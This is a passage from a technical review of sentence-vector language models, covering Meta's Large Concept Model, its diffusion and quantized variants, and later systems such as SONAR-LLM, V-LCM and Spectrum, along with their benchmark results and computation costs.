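For each new sentence, the two-tower model runs its 5-layer contextualizer once and its 13-layer denoiser 40 times, which makes 5 + 40 × 13 = 525 passes through a layer. The one-tower model needs 40 × 32 = 1,280 and Base-LCM needs 32. Guidance adds more passes to both diffusion models. A 24-layer token-level model needs 480 passes to write a 20-token sentence. Layers differ in size, so these counts are a rough guide, but they suggest that diffusion uses up most of the computation the model saves by writing whole sentences. The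 model saves more when reading a long prompt, because each sentence needs only one pass through SONAR's encoder and the small contextualizer, and attention covers far fewer positions.

Barrault and colleagues found no consistent difference in quality between the two designs. They chose the two-tower design for their 7-billion-parameter model because it needs less memory for long contexts.

### Replacing the vector with codes

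The third method turns each sentence vector into a series of choices from fixed lists, so that the model can use a softmax again. Vector quantization replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors. A single codebook of 8,192 entries is far too coarse for all possible sentences, so Barrault and colleagues used 64 of them in sequence. Each codebook approximates what the earlier ones left over:

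r_0 = x

c_k = the entry in codebook k nearest to r_(k−1)

r_k = r_(k−1) − c_k

The sum c_1 + … + c_64 approximates the original vector. If the vectors were single numbers, 7.36 might become 7 + 0.4 − 0.04. Barrault and colleagues built the codebooks by clustering the vectors of 15 million English sentences.

Auto-encoding BLEU rose steadily as the number of codebooks increased, reaching about 70% of the score for the original vectors with all 64. The first entries set the vector's rough position, and so its general meaning, while later entries restore detail. The error that remains after the last codebook probably acts like the noise in the fragility test and changes some of the wording.

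In principle, there are enough codes. Sixty-four choices among 8,192 entries hold 64 × 13 = 832 bits, which by Kuratov and colleagues' formula could specify 49 tokens exactly. But clustering uses those bits to reduce the distance between the original and quantized vectors in every direction, whether or not that direction affects the wording, and 832 bits is less than one bit for each of a SONAR vector's 1,024 numbers. Barrault and colleagues point out that SONAR wasn't trained to make its vectors easy to quantize. They recovered part of the loss by training the decoder further on the quantized vectors of 1.2 million sentences.

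To generate a sentence, the model starts from a vector of zeros and adds one entry from each codebook in turn. Barrault and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the entry. The discrete version computes a softmax over the 8,192 entries and trains with cross-entropy, like a token-level model. The continuous version trains with a squared-error loss to predict the whole sentence vector, given the sum so far. It then adds an entry close to the difference between its prediction and that sum. Each entry narrows the range of possible sentences, so the averaging does less harm as the sum grows, as in diffusion.

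### The 1.6-billion-parameter comparison

Barrault and colleagues trained all five versions on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each version had about 1.6 billion trainable parameters and trained for 250,000 steps, with about 229,000 sentences per step. They then had the models predict each next sentence in real text from four sources, given the actual sentences before it.

Perplexity was not available as a measure, because the models do not assign a probability to the true sentence. Barrault and colleagues used several substitutes. One is the distance between the predicted vector and the true one. The round-trip distance is the same measurement after decoding the prediction into text and encoding that text again. Contrastive accuracy is the share of other sentences in the batch that are further from the prediction than the true sentence is, so guessing would give about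 50%. Mutual information measures how much the context helps GPT-2 to predict the generated sentence s:

MI = [ log p(s | previous ten sentences) − log p(s) ] / number of tokens in s

If the sentence has nothing to do with the context, the score is around zero.

After this test, the researchers trained the models further to write stories on request and compared the results with reference stories. ROUGE-L, scored from 0 to 100, measures the longest series of words in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Coherence, scored from 0 to 1, comes from a separate model trained to tell natural texts from texts with shuffled sentences. The first four columns of scores below are for C4, and the last two are for the stories.

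| Model | Distance | Round-trip distance | Contrastive accuracy | Mutual information | Story ROUGE-L | Story coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (Base-LCM) | 0.204 | 0.261 | 69.1% | −0.105 | 23.69 | 0.482 |
| One-tower diffusion | 0.279 | 0.273 | 77.1% | 1.110 | 33.40 | 0.968 |
| Two-tower diffusion | 0.265 | 0.261 | 75.4% | 1.134 | 33.64 | 0.938 |
| Quantized, continuous | 0.279 | 0.283 | 77.2% | 0.715 | 30.87 | 0.847 |
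| Quantized, discrete | 0.270 | 0.282 | 75.0% | 0.359 | 28.01 | 0.704 |
| Token-level model | – | – | – | – | 34.88 | 0.984 |

The squared-error model came closest to the true vectors but wrote the worst text, as the toy example suggests. Its distance rose from 0.204 to 0.261 on the round trip, while the two-tower model's barely changed. The decoder can only write actual sentences, so it moved the averaged vector to a nearby sentence, and the model lost its advantage in distance. A greater distance isn't necessarily a fault in a model that samples. In the toy example, picking one of the two real sentences at random gives an average squared error of 2, twice that of the useless midpoint.

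The gap is largest in mutual information. If the logarithms are natural, the two-tower model's score of 1.134 means the context made each token of its sentences about three times as probable on average. The context made the tokens of the squared-error model's sentences slightly less probable. The results on Wikipedia, short stories and books followed the same pattern.

Guidance accounts for part of this gap, because it raises mutual information and Base-LCM, the squared-error model, does not use it. Copying also raises mutual information, since a sentence that repeats the context is easy to predict from it. Barrault and colleagues measured how similar each generated sentence was to its closest match in the context, relative to the same figure for the true next sentence. On C4, the ratio was 2.27 for the two-tower model and 1.96 for Base-LCM, so both stayed much closer to the earlier text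 than a human writer did. Copying can't explain the whole gap, however, because Base-LCM had a high ratio and still scored below zero on mutual information.

An experiment with noise schedules also supports the averaging explanation. Concentrating the two-tower model's training on a narrow band of noise levels lowered its distance on C4 to 0.252, but also lowered its contrastive accuracy to 70.6% and its mutual information to 0.936. Barrault and colleagues compare this behaviour to the squared-error model's. Spreading training over a wide range of noise levels had the opposite effect, with a distance of 0.307, an accuracy of 80.3% and mutual information of 1.154. Giving fragile sentences less weight in the loss improved contrastive accuracy by one or two points but slightly reduced mutual information, and the team kept the unweighted loss.

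The token-level model in the last row had 1.4 billion parameters, against 1.6 billion for the LCMs, and was trained on the same text. The models weren't matched for compute, and the LCM count leaves out SONAR's encoder and decoder, which had also been trained on a large body of translations. Every LCM still scored below the token-level model, although the diffusion models came close.

A later test found a much wider gap between the diffusion model and a token-level model. In *SONAR-LLM*, Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) used Meta's official code to train squared-error and two-tower (diffusion) LCMs on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. At the largest size, nominally 900 million parameters, the models wrote the third sentence of a story from the first two. ROUGE-L was 26.1 for squared error, 31.2 for diffusion and 39.4 for a token-level model. OpenAI's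 GPT-4o graded the grammar of longer continuations at 2.1, 3.9 and 9.1 respectively. The models ranked in the same order as in Meta's test, but the diffusion model was 8.2 ROUGE-L points behind the token-level model instead of 1.2. This may be partly because Meta's test scored whole stories, which share many common words in the same order even when their content differs. The diffusion model's low grammar score is stronger evidence of a real weakness, because SONAR's decoder writes fluent English when it receives the vector of a real sentence.

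### Predicting a plan first

Barrault and colleagues also tested whether adding a level of planning above the sentence would help, as their argument implies. They divided documents into paragraphs and had Llama-3.1-8B write a short description of each paragraph's topic. They then trained a one-tower LCM to predict a break at the end of each paragraph, followed by a vector for a description of what comes next. The model writes the following sentences with that plan in its context. Because the plan is a sentence vector, the SONAR decoder can turn it into text that a person can check.

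Llama-3.1-8B graded the coherence of the finished texts from 0 to 5. Texts written with plans averaged 2.82, and those from a model of the same size without plans averaged 2.74. The difference is statistically significant but small, about an eighth of the typical spread between texts. It could come from the planning or from the training data, because only the planning model learned from descriptions by a stronger language model.

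### Why the next sentence is harder to predict than the next token

Barrault and colleagues conclude that predicting the next sentence is substantially harder than predicting the next token, even with a long context. An LCM has no list of candidate sentences to choose from, and most sentences occur only once even in a very large collection of text, whereas a token-level model sees common tokens many times in training. An LCM therefore has to generalize from sentences that are nearby in SONAR's space. But SONAR's training only ensured that sentences with very similar meanings have nearby vectors, and consecutive sentences in a document are usually only loosely related. Smaller units would recur more often, but Barrault and colleagues caution that splitting a long sentence doesn't necessarily separate its ideas.

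They also point to the lack of a normalized probability, meaning one that adds up to 1 over all possible continuations. In theory, diffusion can learn the right distribution, but their models produce samples without scores, so a program can't compare candidate sentences and keep the most probable sequence, as it can with tokens. The softmax also helps in training, because raising the probability of the right token lowers that of every other token. In the pens problem, cross-entropy penalizes a model for giving probability to 28 instead of 29, however similar the two numbers are. The LCM's loss depends on distance, so the loss for "36 − 7 = 28" is small if its vector is close to that of the correct sentence. Barrault and colleagues say this contrast matters for multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics.

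The discrete quantized model has a softmax, yet it wrote worse stories than the continuous quantized model and both diffusion models. Barrault and colleagues suggest that predicting codebook entries may be harder. Picking one of 8,192 entries 64 times also allows 2^832 combinations, so nearly every sentence still has its own code, and the model still has few repeated examples to learn from.

Finally, a small error can produce a vector that matches no valid sentence. SONAR's space is continuous, but the sentences in it are separate points, and the squared-error loss does not specify where those points are. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that predicts vectors for groups of tokens, raises the same objection to direct regression, that the loss measures the distance to the target but does not define which vectors are valid.

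Barrault and colleagues mainly proposed a better vector space. They considered training the encoder together with the LCM, which could make the vectors easier to predict. However, the vectors might no longer mean the same thing in every language, and preventing this would require all the training data to be multilingual.

Other researchers have used the frozen space for different tasks. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (Qiu et al.) added images and video to the LCM with the same diffusion objective. The resulting model matched leading vision-language models at captioning and answering questions, and significantly outperformed them in 61 of the 62 languages tested. Sentence vectors suit captioning because a near-synonym rarely makes a caption wrong.

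## How the 7-billion-parameter Large Concept Model compared with token-level models

In December 2024, Barrault and colleagues scaled the two-tower diffusion model from 1.6 to 7 billion parameters and compared it with token-level models of similar size from that year. They saw long-form writing as the main challenge for an LCM, so nearly all the tests involved summarizing a text or expanding a summary.

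### Training and baselines

The larger model has 5 layers in its contextualizer and 14 in its denoiser, each 4,096 numbers wide. Its training text contained 2.3 billion documents, with 142.4 billion sentences and 2.7 trillion tokens, or about 19 tokens per sentence. Training ran on 256 data-centre processors for 124,000 steps of about a million sentences each, a little less than one pass through the text. The model can read up to 2,048 sentences at once, compared with 128 for the smaller versions.

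Barrault and colleagues then trained the model to follow instructions, using examples whose answers totaled 53 million sentences. They followed the recipe of Flan, a Google collection of instruction data.

The main baselines were instruction-following versions of Google's Gemma-7B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Their parameter counts only roughly match the LCM's, which again leaves out SONAR. Llama 3.1 was also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as the LCM.

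### Summaries of news articles

The first test used two collections of news articles with reference summaries written by people. A typical CNN DailyMail summary has four sentences, while an XSum summary has one. Barrault and colleagues scored the models' summaries with ROUGE-L and several other measures, all from 0 to 1:

- Copying is the share of the article's three-word sequences that reappear in the summary.
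- Fluency is the average probability that a sentence is acceptable English, as estimated by a classifier trained on sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable.
- Attribution is a second classifier's estimate of the probability that everything in the summary comes from the article.
- Coverage is a similar estimate of the probability that the summary captures the article's main ideas.

| Articles | Summary by | ROUGE-L | Copying | Fluency | Attribution | Coverage |
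|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN DailyMail | LCM | 36.47 | 0.177 | 0.767 | 0.723 | 0.459 |
| CNN DailyMail | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.97 | 0.248 | 0.973 | 0.763 | 0.692 |
| CNN DailyMail | Mistral-7B | 36.06 | 0.200 | 0.972 | 0.780 | 0.676 |
| CNN DailyMail | Human reference | – | 0.170 | 0.850 | 0.683 | 0.586 |
| XSum | LCM | 23.71 | 0.106 | 0.683 | 0.358 | 0.284 |
| XSum | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.35 | 0.186 | 0.941 | 0.687 | 0.658 |
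| XSum | Mistral-7B | 21.22 | 0.162 | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.621 |
| XSum | Human reference | – | 0.108 | 0.987 | 0.352 | 0.418 |

The LCM has the highest ROUGE-L in the table on both collections, but the lowest fluency and coverage. (T5-3B, an older Google model trained specifically on CNN DailyMail, reached a ROUGE-L of 37.56 there.)

ROUGE-L rewards summaries that resemble the reference in length as well as wording. It combines the share of the summary's words that match the reference, P, with the share of the reference's words that the summary matches, R:

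ROUGE-L = 100 × 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference has 20 words, a 20-word summary that matches 5 of them scores 25, but a 60-word summary that matches 8 scores only 20. A chat model that writes three sentences where the reference has one will therefore lose points for length. The LCM may also have learned the references' style from Flan, which includes both news collections.

The LCM copied about as little as the human writers did, which suggests it rephrased the articles. Some of the rephrasing may come from SONAR's decoder, which can swap in synonyms even when the model has in effect copied a sentence's vector.

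Barrault and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may favour text written by language models, since the human references also score below the token-level models. That is plausible for fluency on CNN DailyMail, where the references score 0.850 and Llama 0.973. But on XSum, the references have the highest fluency, at 0.987, and the LCM has 0.683. A bias towards machine-written text also can't easily explain why the LCM scores below the human references for fluency and coverage on both collections, because the LCM's summaries are machine-written too.

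On XSum, the LCM scored 0.358 for attribution, well below Llama's 0.687 but close to the human references' 0.352. Each reference is the opening sentence of a news story, which often contains facts that the rest of the story doesn't repeat. The LCM may have learned to write that kind of sentence, including the unsupported facts.

### Long documents and summary expansion

Barrault and colleagues argue that an explicit hierarchy makes long texts more coherent. If so, the LCM should do relatively well on long documents. They tested this with 249 documents of about 5,000 words, asking for summaries of 5%, 10% and 20% of the original length.

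| Model | ROUGE-L at 5% | ROUGE-L at 10% | ROUGE-L at 20% | Actual lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCM | 26.88 | 29.38 | 31.74 | 6.0%, 8.9%, 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.67 | 42.85 | 46.92 | 7.6%, 12.8%, 17.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 25.21 | 29.25 | 33.32 | 10.7%, 15.0%, 25.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.36 | 25.00 | 28.82 | 51.2%, 54.9%, 49.3% |

The LCM scored far below Llama, and the gap grew from 11 points to 15 as the summaries got longer. The LCM came closest to the requested length when asked for summaries 5% or 10% as long as the original. Mistral's summaries were about half as long as the original regardless of the length requested, so the LCM's lead over Mistral mostly reflects Mistral's failure to follow the instruction.

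At the 5% length, the LCM scored higher than Llama for attribution (0.628 against 0.488) but lower for coverage (0.196 against 0.314). The other two lengths show the same pattern. The LCM's summaries thus stayed closer to the source than Llama's but missed more of the main points. Barrault and colleagues credit the LCM with high coverage scores here, but their results show high attribution and low coverage.

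Barrault and colleagues note that the LCM was trained on few long documents. They also suggest that Llama may have been trained on the test documents, since it did not do as well relative to the other models on the short news articles. Either could explain part of the gap.

In the expansion test, the models had to write a longer article from a news summary. On CNN DailyMail, the LCM had a ROUGE-L score of 30.85 and Llama had 37.76. On XSum, the scores were 23.82 and 28.84. Many different articles could plausibly expand the same summary, so a low score does not necessarily mean the model failed. Barrault and colleagues attribute the LCM's lower scores to SONAR's decoder, which was trained on translation and tends to paraphrase.

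The LCM's expansions were also less fluent, which paraphrasing doesn't explain. On CNN DailyMail, they scored 0.474 for fluency, compared with 0.844 for Llama and more than 0.95 for the other two models. The predicted vectors are probably at fault, since the decoder is fluent when it works from real ones. The LCM scored 0.767 when it summarized articles from the same collection. A summary can stay near the vectors of the source sentences, whereas an expansion has to move away from them, and each new prediction builds on earlier ones that may already be slightly wrong.

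The 7-billion-parameter model had no planning level. Adding one might have helped, but the gain in the separate planning experiment was small, and the model that graded coherence there agreed only moderately with human judges (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

### Languages the model had not seen

The LCM's transformer learned only from English, but it can summarize an article in any language that SONAR can encode and decode. Barrault and colleagues tested this on XLSum, a collection of news summaries, in 42 languages. In English, the LCM scored 23.5 on ROUGE-L and Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.7. Averaged over the six tested languages that both models officially support, the LCM scored 20.2 and Llama scored 19.7.

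English is one of those six languages and accounts for nearly all of the difference. The other five are French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, and their average can be worked out from the published figures:

LCM: (6 × 20.2 − 23.5) / 5 ≈ 19.5

Llama: (6 × 19.7 − 20.7) / 5 = 19.5

The two models therefore performed equally well outside English. That is still a good result for the LCM, because its transformer had seen no text in those languages, while Llama had trained on all of them. The LCM also scored above 20 in several languages with little available text, including Burmese, Hausa, Welsh and Southern Pashto, and reached 30.4 in Vietnamese. Scores in different languages aren't directly comparable, because ROUGE-L depends on how a program divides each language into words.

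SONAR's encoder and decoder had already learned the languages from translations, so they were not new to the whole system. A token-level model could get similar help from a translation system that turned the article into English and the summary back into the original language. Comparing the LCM with this combination would show whether predicting sentence vectors has an advantage beyond SONAR's knowledge of languages.

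### What the model costs to run

A document of 128 sentences with 20 tokens each takes up 2,560 positions in a token-level model and 128 in the LCM's transformer. The number of pairs that attention compares falls from 2,560² = 6,553,600 to 128² = 16,384, a 400-fold reduction. SONAR's encoder also compares the tokens within each sentence, which adds 128 × 20² = 51,200 pairs and lowers the reduction to 97-fold per layer.

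At this length, however, attention accounts for only a small part of the computation. A transformer does roughly two operations per parameter for every token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 41 trillion operations for 2,560 tokens. In a model with Llama-3.1-8B's dimensions (32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide), attention adds about 1.7 trillion, or 4% of the total. Attention would need as many operations as everything else only if the text were about 60,000 tokens long.

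For the remaining 96%, the saving depends on whether the model is processing input or generating text. The table shows the number of passes through layers of width 4,096 for the same 128 sentences.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | LCM |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2,560 × 32 = 81,920 | 128 × 5 = 640, plus encoding |
| Writing without guidance | 81,920 | 128 × (5 + 40 × 14) = 72,320, plus decoding |
| Writing with guidance | 81,920 | 128 × (5 + 80 × 14) = 144,000, plus decoding |

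Encoding and decoding each need another 2,560 × 24 = 61,440 passes through SONAR's layers. These layers are a quarter as wide, so each pass takes roughly a tenth as much compute. The LCM therefore uses much less compute to read a long document, but saves little or none when writing one. It does have a speed advantage, because it continues from its predicted vectors and SONAR can decode many sentences at the same time.

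Barrault and colleagues counted operations in more detail, including those for the prompt, the output and SONAR. They found that the LCM's computation grew much more slowly with text length than that of token-level models, which needed less computation only when sentences had 10 tokens or fewer. In the rough count above, which covers only writing, the break-even point is about 18 tokens per sentence without guidance and 35 with it, even before decoding is included. Including the prompt probably lowers the threshold, since the LCM saves the most computation when reading. In both counts, longer sentences favour the LCM, but they are also harder for SONAR to reconstruct.

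### Abilities the evaluation left out

Barrault and colleagues did not test the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, multi-step reasoning, multiple-choice questions or general knowledge, and the published comparison has no human ratings of the texts. They argue that rephrasing a document's essential points requires some understanding and reasoning. But a summary's content is already in the source, whereas in the pens problem the model has to work out 36 and 29 itself. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether the LCM could solve that problem, and the fragility of numbers in SONAR's space is some reason to doubt that it could. Barrault and colleagues acknowledge that the LCM was far behind the leading models of the time, and they expected that catching up would require a better design and more than 70 billion parameters.

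### Adding images and video

Meta researchers returned to the model in V-LCM, which Qiu et al. presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. V-LCM depends on V-SONAR, an encoder that maps images and videos to vectors in SONAR's space. To build V-SONAR, Qiu et al. took an existing vision network, which processes eight frames from each clip, and added a small network that combines the results into one vector of 1,024 numbers. They trained V-SONAR to minimize the squared distance between this vector and the SONAR vector of the clip's caption. Averaging over the possible targets probably does less harm here than in next-sentence prediction, because different captions of the same clip tend to be paraphrases.

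The 7-billion-parameter LCM could use these vectors without any training on images or video. On PE-Video, a set of short clips, its captions scored 25.5 on ROUGE-L, compared with 27.4 for the best vision-language model of similar size. Its summaries of one- to five-minute videos scored 21.5, compared with 29.1 for the best similar-sized model.

Qiu et al. then tested whether the LCM used information in the vectors that their decoded text lacked. They gave it either the original video vectors or vectors that SONAR had decoded into captions and encoded again. The summaries were better with the original vectors for short, medium and long videos, and the difference grew with length. The original vectors therefore contained useful information that was lost in the conversion to text and back. The captions were readable, but they were an incomplete account of the LCM's input.

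Qiu et al. made V-LCM by training the LCM further on M3IT, a collection of instructions about images and videos in 80 languages. They compared V-LCM with 13 vision-language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The scores below are ROUGE-L, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | V-LCM | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions (COCO) | 38.8 | 36.3 |
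| Questions about videos (ActivityNet-QA) | 63.6 | 53.7 |
| Questions about videos (IVQA) | 63.9 | 54.2 |
| Questions about named people and things (ViQuAE) | 39.4 | 50.2 |
| Questions about text in document images (VisualMRC) | 34.1 | 57.4 |
| Multiple-choice science questions (ScienceQA) | 76.2% | 93.1% |

V-LCM was trained on M3IT, the source of all six tests, but Qiu et al. describe no such training for the other models. This training exposed V-LCM to the expected style of answer, which strongly affects ROUGE-L scores. On ActivityNet-QA, for instance, the 2-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL scored 53.7 and the 7-billion-parameter version only 41.9. The larger model is unlikely to understand videos less well, so the scores probably depend partly on how a model words its answers.

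V-LCM did worst where exact details matter. One vector per image leaves little room for a page of text, which may explain the result on document images. In one multiple-choice example, V-LCM picked the right option, about a parachute with a 1-metre vent, but changed "vent" to "air leak" when repeating it. It also described a street scene as "A large building is walking near the corner of a street." That sentence is grammatical but makes no sense, so correct grammar in a decoded sentence doesn't show that the model predicted a sensible vector.

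V-LCM outperformed Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Meta's PLM-8B in 61 of 62 languages, all except Dutch. The lead was small in some widely spoken languages, such as French, and large in Burmese, Tajik and Telugu. PLM-8B does not support some of the languages, including Urdu and Tamil. SONAR's language coverage is a likely cause of the lead, but V-LCM also had the advantage of multilingual training on M3IT.

V-LCM still uses the original SONAR space because the LCM had learned to predict vectors in it. OmniSONAR would probably be a better basis. Janeiro and colleagues report that it averaged 74.1 on tests of classification and sentence similarity, compared with 63.3 for SONAR. Qiu et al. trained V-SONAR on each space and searched for the video that matched a caption. On Vatex, a set of videos with short captions, the right video came first 40.8% of the time with OmniSONAR and 11.9% with SONAR. The gap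 was smaller on two other sets. Moving the LCM to OmniSONAR would require retraining its transformer, since the old and new vectors are not interchangeable.

### Tests outside Meta

Barrault and colleagues published their training code, which lets other groups build LCMs. Repeating the 7-billion-parameter run would take trillions of tokens and hundreds of processors, so smaller models are a more practical test. Dragunov and colleagues, who worked outside Meta, compared smaller models on TinyStories. Their comparison doesn't check the larger model's summarization scores, but their diffusion model's low grammar score suggests that the LCM's fluency problems are not limited to Meta's training run or to news articles.

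## Sentence-level models trained on the words they produce

The Large Concept Model's (LCM's) loss depends only on vectors, so a prediction can be close to its target and still decode to a wrong number or a clumsy sentence. Several later models keep sentence vectors as the context but compute the loss from the words of the next sentence. Their results help determine whether the LCM performed worse than token-level models because of its loss or because a sentence is too large a unit to predict.

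### SONAR-LLM: a loss that passes through the decoder

SONAR-LLM, which Dragunov and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes little apart from the loss. Its transformer reads one SONAR vector per sentence and predicts a vector ẑ for the next sentence, and SONAR's encoder and decoder stay frozen. During training, the program gives ẑ to the decoder and adds up the cross-entropy for the tokens w_1 to w_n of the true next sentence:

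L = − Σ_k log p(w_k | ẑ, w_1, …, w_(k−1))

In *Sentence-level text processing proved to be comparable to traditional LLMs* (Khamadeev and Dragunov, 2025), the decoder uses teacher forcing: it predicts each token from ẑ and the correct earlier tokens, not from its own output. Backpropagation through the decoder then computes how the loss would change with each of the 1,024 numbers in ẑ, and the program uses this to adjust the transformer. The decoder's weights do not change.

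Suppose the true next sentence in the pens problem is "36 − 7 = 29." and the decoder, given ẑ, assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of five tokens but only 0.2 to the sixth, "29". The loss is −5 ln 0.9 − ln 0.2, or about 2.14, of which "29" contributes 1.61. Training therefore moves ẑ mainly in directions that make "29" more probable. Squared error weights all directions equally, even though a short move in one direction may change the number while a longer move in another makes no noticeable difference to the sentence.

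The new loss also changes what the model learns when a text could continue in several ways. In the earlier example, "She took the train" and "She stayed at home" are equally likely. If a vector makes the decoder give each sentence a probability of 0.5, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever sentence follows. A vector that gives 0.99 to the train and 0.01 to staying at home has an average loss of 2.31. Training therefore still favours an undecided vector, as it did with squared error, but the decoder can turn this one into either sentence rather than a blend, because only one of the two endings fits once it has written "She took". However, the decoder learned from the vectors of real sentences, so it may not have a suitable undecided vector for every context.

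A vector that leaves several next sentences possible also doesn't record which one the decoder wrote. If a program added that vector to the context, the model would make its next prediction without information about whether she had left the house. Encoding the written sentence again solves this but takes extra computation.

Diffusion lets the LCM sample sentences but not score them. With SONAR-LLM, the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, which can be used to compute perplexity and compare candidate sentences. Generation is also simpler, because the transformer runs once per sentence and needs no denoising steps. The added computation is in training, where the decoder has to process every token of the text and pass the gradient back through all its layers.

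Dragunov and colleagues trained models of 39 million to 1.3 billion parameters. On TinyStories, SONAR-LLM improved with size at least as well as the squared-error and diffusion LCMs. Trends in squared distance and cross-entropy are hard to compare, so the generated text is better evidence. On measures of word overlap such as ROUGE-L, SONAR-LLM matched the token-level model and outperformed both LCMs. GPT-4o also graded SONAR-LLM's stories above those of both LCMs for grammar, coherence, creativity and plot. Khamadeev and Dragunov acknowledge that SONAR-LLM did not surpass token-level models on every test.

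Because TinyStories is an easy test, Dragunov and colleagues also trained the models on a mixture of instructions and general English text. SONAR-LLM again did better than the earlier sentence-level models at summarizing articles from XSum and CNN DailyMail.

They then repeated the training with the decoder unfrozen, so that it could adapt to the predicted vectors. Cross-entropy improved, but the summaries did not. On tests where the model must retrieve a number or code hidden in a long text, unfreezing the decoder nearly doubled the share of exact answers. The frozen decoder was apparently good enough for prose but much worse at reproducing exact symbols, as one would expect given how fragile numbers are in SONAR's space.

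Dragunov and colleagues calculate that SONAR-LLM needs less computation than a token-level model for texts longer than 4,096 tokens. By their estimate, its total computation grows almost linearly with length up to a million tokens, because attention compares so few sentence vectors. These are theoretical counts of operations, not measured speeds.

### Spectrum: sentence vectors in, tokens out

Spectrum, Meta's successor to the LCM, outputs tokens instead of sentence vectors. Janeiro and colleagues built it from two transformers. The "SONAR tower" reads a document as a sequence of OmniSONAR vectors, one per sentence. The "token tower", initialized from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, reads a prompt and writes the answer, both in tokens. New attention layers let the token tower use the SONAR tower's output at each step.

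The SONAR tower has only 6 layers, but they are 8,192 dimensions wide and hold 5 billion parameters. The tower and the new attention layers together add 6.5 billion parameters to the 3 billion in the token tower and the 1.5 billion in OmniSONAR's encoder.

Janeiro and colleagues trained the system on English text alone, in four stages:

1. The SONAR tower learns by itself to predict the next sentence vector. A contrastive loss, like the one in OmniSONAR's own training, led to better results later on than squared error.
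2. Both towers together predict the words of the next sentence, with the token tower frozen. As in SONAR-LLM, the gradient of the cross-entropy passes through frozen layers to reach the part that handles sentence vectors.
3. The program cuts each document at a random point. The SONAR tower reads the first part as vectors, and the token tower, still frozen, predicts the whole of the second part.
4. The token tower's weights are free to change, and the system learns to follow instructions on tasks such as summarizing, classification and answering questions about a document.

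The second stage is very efficient because a document of 50 sentences provides 50 predictions in one pass, with contexts of 0 to 49 sentences. Masks make this possible by limiting the words of each sentence to information from each other and from the vectors of earlier sentences. But the token tower never learns to continue past the end of a sentence, and many of the final tasks require longer answers. The masks also prevent the SONAR tower from using later sentences to interpret earlier ones, which would help when the whole document is available from the start. Janeiro and colleagues added the third stage to remove both restrictions.

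From that stage on, the token tower can attend to all the text it has generated. It generates text like any other token-level model, and the sentence vectors serve only as a compact, multilingual representation of the input.

In the tests below, the document may be in any of the tested languages, while the question and answer are in English. XBelebele consists of multiple-choice questions about passages in 122 language variants. In SIB200 and Taxi1500, the task is to identify the topic of a short text, which in Taxi1500 comes from the Bible. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

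| Test | Spectrum | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBelebele | 61.85 | 53.03 | 63.06 |
| SIB200 | 79.95 | 65.69 | 66.07 |
| Taxi1500 | 36.9 | 19.67 | 24.18 |

Janeiro and colleagues report that Spectrum scores 16% higher than Llama 3.2 3B on XBelebele. This is a relative gain, equal to 8.8 percentage points. Spectrum trails the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 1.2 points. XBelebele is the fairest of these tests because it has no training set. Spectrum's larger leads on SIB200 and Taxi1500 are less impressive because its training included the English examples from both, which taught it the expected categories.

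Llama 3.2 3B is a reasonable match for Spectrum in computation, but Spectrum has more than three times as many parameters, even excluding OmniSONAR. Most of these parameters process one vector per sentence, so they run far less often than those of a token-level model. Janeiro and colleagues calculate that Spectrum needs two to six times fewer operations than the Llama models for long documents and answers of moderate length. Spectrum can also store the SONAR tower's output and reuse it for further questions about the same document.

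Janeiro and colleagues tested Spectrum on XHellaswag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, before the fourth stage, when the token tower was still identical to Llama 3.2 3B. Spectrum did worse than Llama in English but nearly ten points better in languages with little available text. This suggests that its advantage comes from OmniSONAR's multilingual ability. In English, which Llama already handles well, reading a passage through sentence vectors lowered accuracy somewhat. The vectors may lack detail, or the new attention layers may have had too little training compared with Llama's own.

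The same shared space lets Spectrum answer questions about recordings, although it never trained on speech. On a spoken version of XBelebele, it scored 62.7% from audio and 63.6% from the corresponding text. The LCM could write in any language that SONAR can decode, whereas Spectrum learned to write only English.

### Reasoning one sentence at a time

*Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* tests sentence-level prediction on problems that take several steps to solve, which Spectrum and SONAR-LLM did not have to do. It first appeared in May 2025 as *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on each task, then made each model into an encoder, a decoder and a "latent model" that reads the question and predicts a vector for each reasoning step. The loss is again the cross-entropy of the step's words, computed through a frozen decoder, plus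 a contrastive term.

Hwang and colleagues compared two kinds of sentence vector. A semantic vector comes from an encoder trained to let the decoder reproduce the sentence, much as in SONAR. A contextual vector comes from an encoder that reads the question and the steps so far, and the decoder must write the next step from that vector. After the step "3 × 12 = 36." in the pens problem, the decoder must produce "3 × 12 = 36." from the semantic vector and "36 − 7 = 29." from the contextual vector. A contextual vector can omit anything in the earlier text that does not help with the next step.

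They also compared two ways of running the model. In Discretized mode, the decoder turns each predicted vector into a sentence, and the encoder turns that sentence back into a vector before the model continues. In Continuous mode, the model continues directly from the predicted vector, and only the final answer has to be decoded into text.

For R steps of L tokens each, leaving out the question, the computation for attention grows roughly as follows:

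Written chain of thought: L²R²

Discretized mode with semantic vectors: R² + L²R

Continuous mode: R²

With four steps of six tokens, these come to 576, 160 and 16. The saving is much smaller in practice, because every version also processes the question token by token, and attention is only part of the computation. The table gives the average computation per problem, in billions of operations, for the Continuous mode with contextual vectors.

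| Task | Question length | Steps | Tokens per step | Chain of thought | Continuous mode | Saving |
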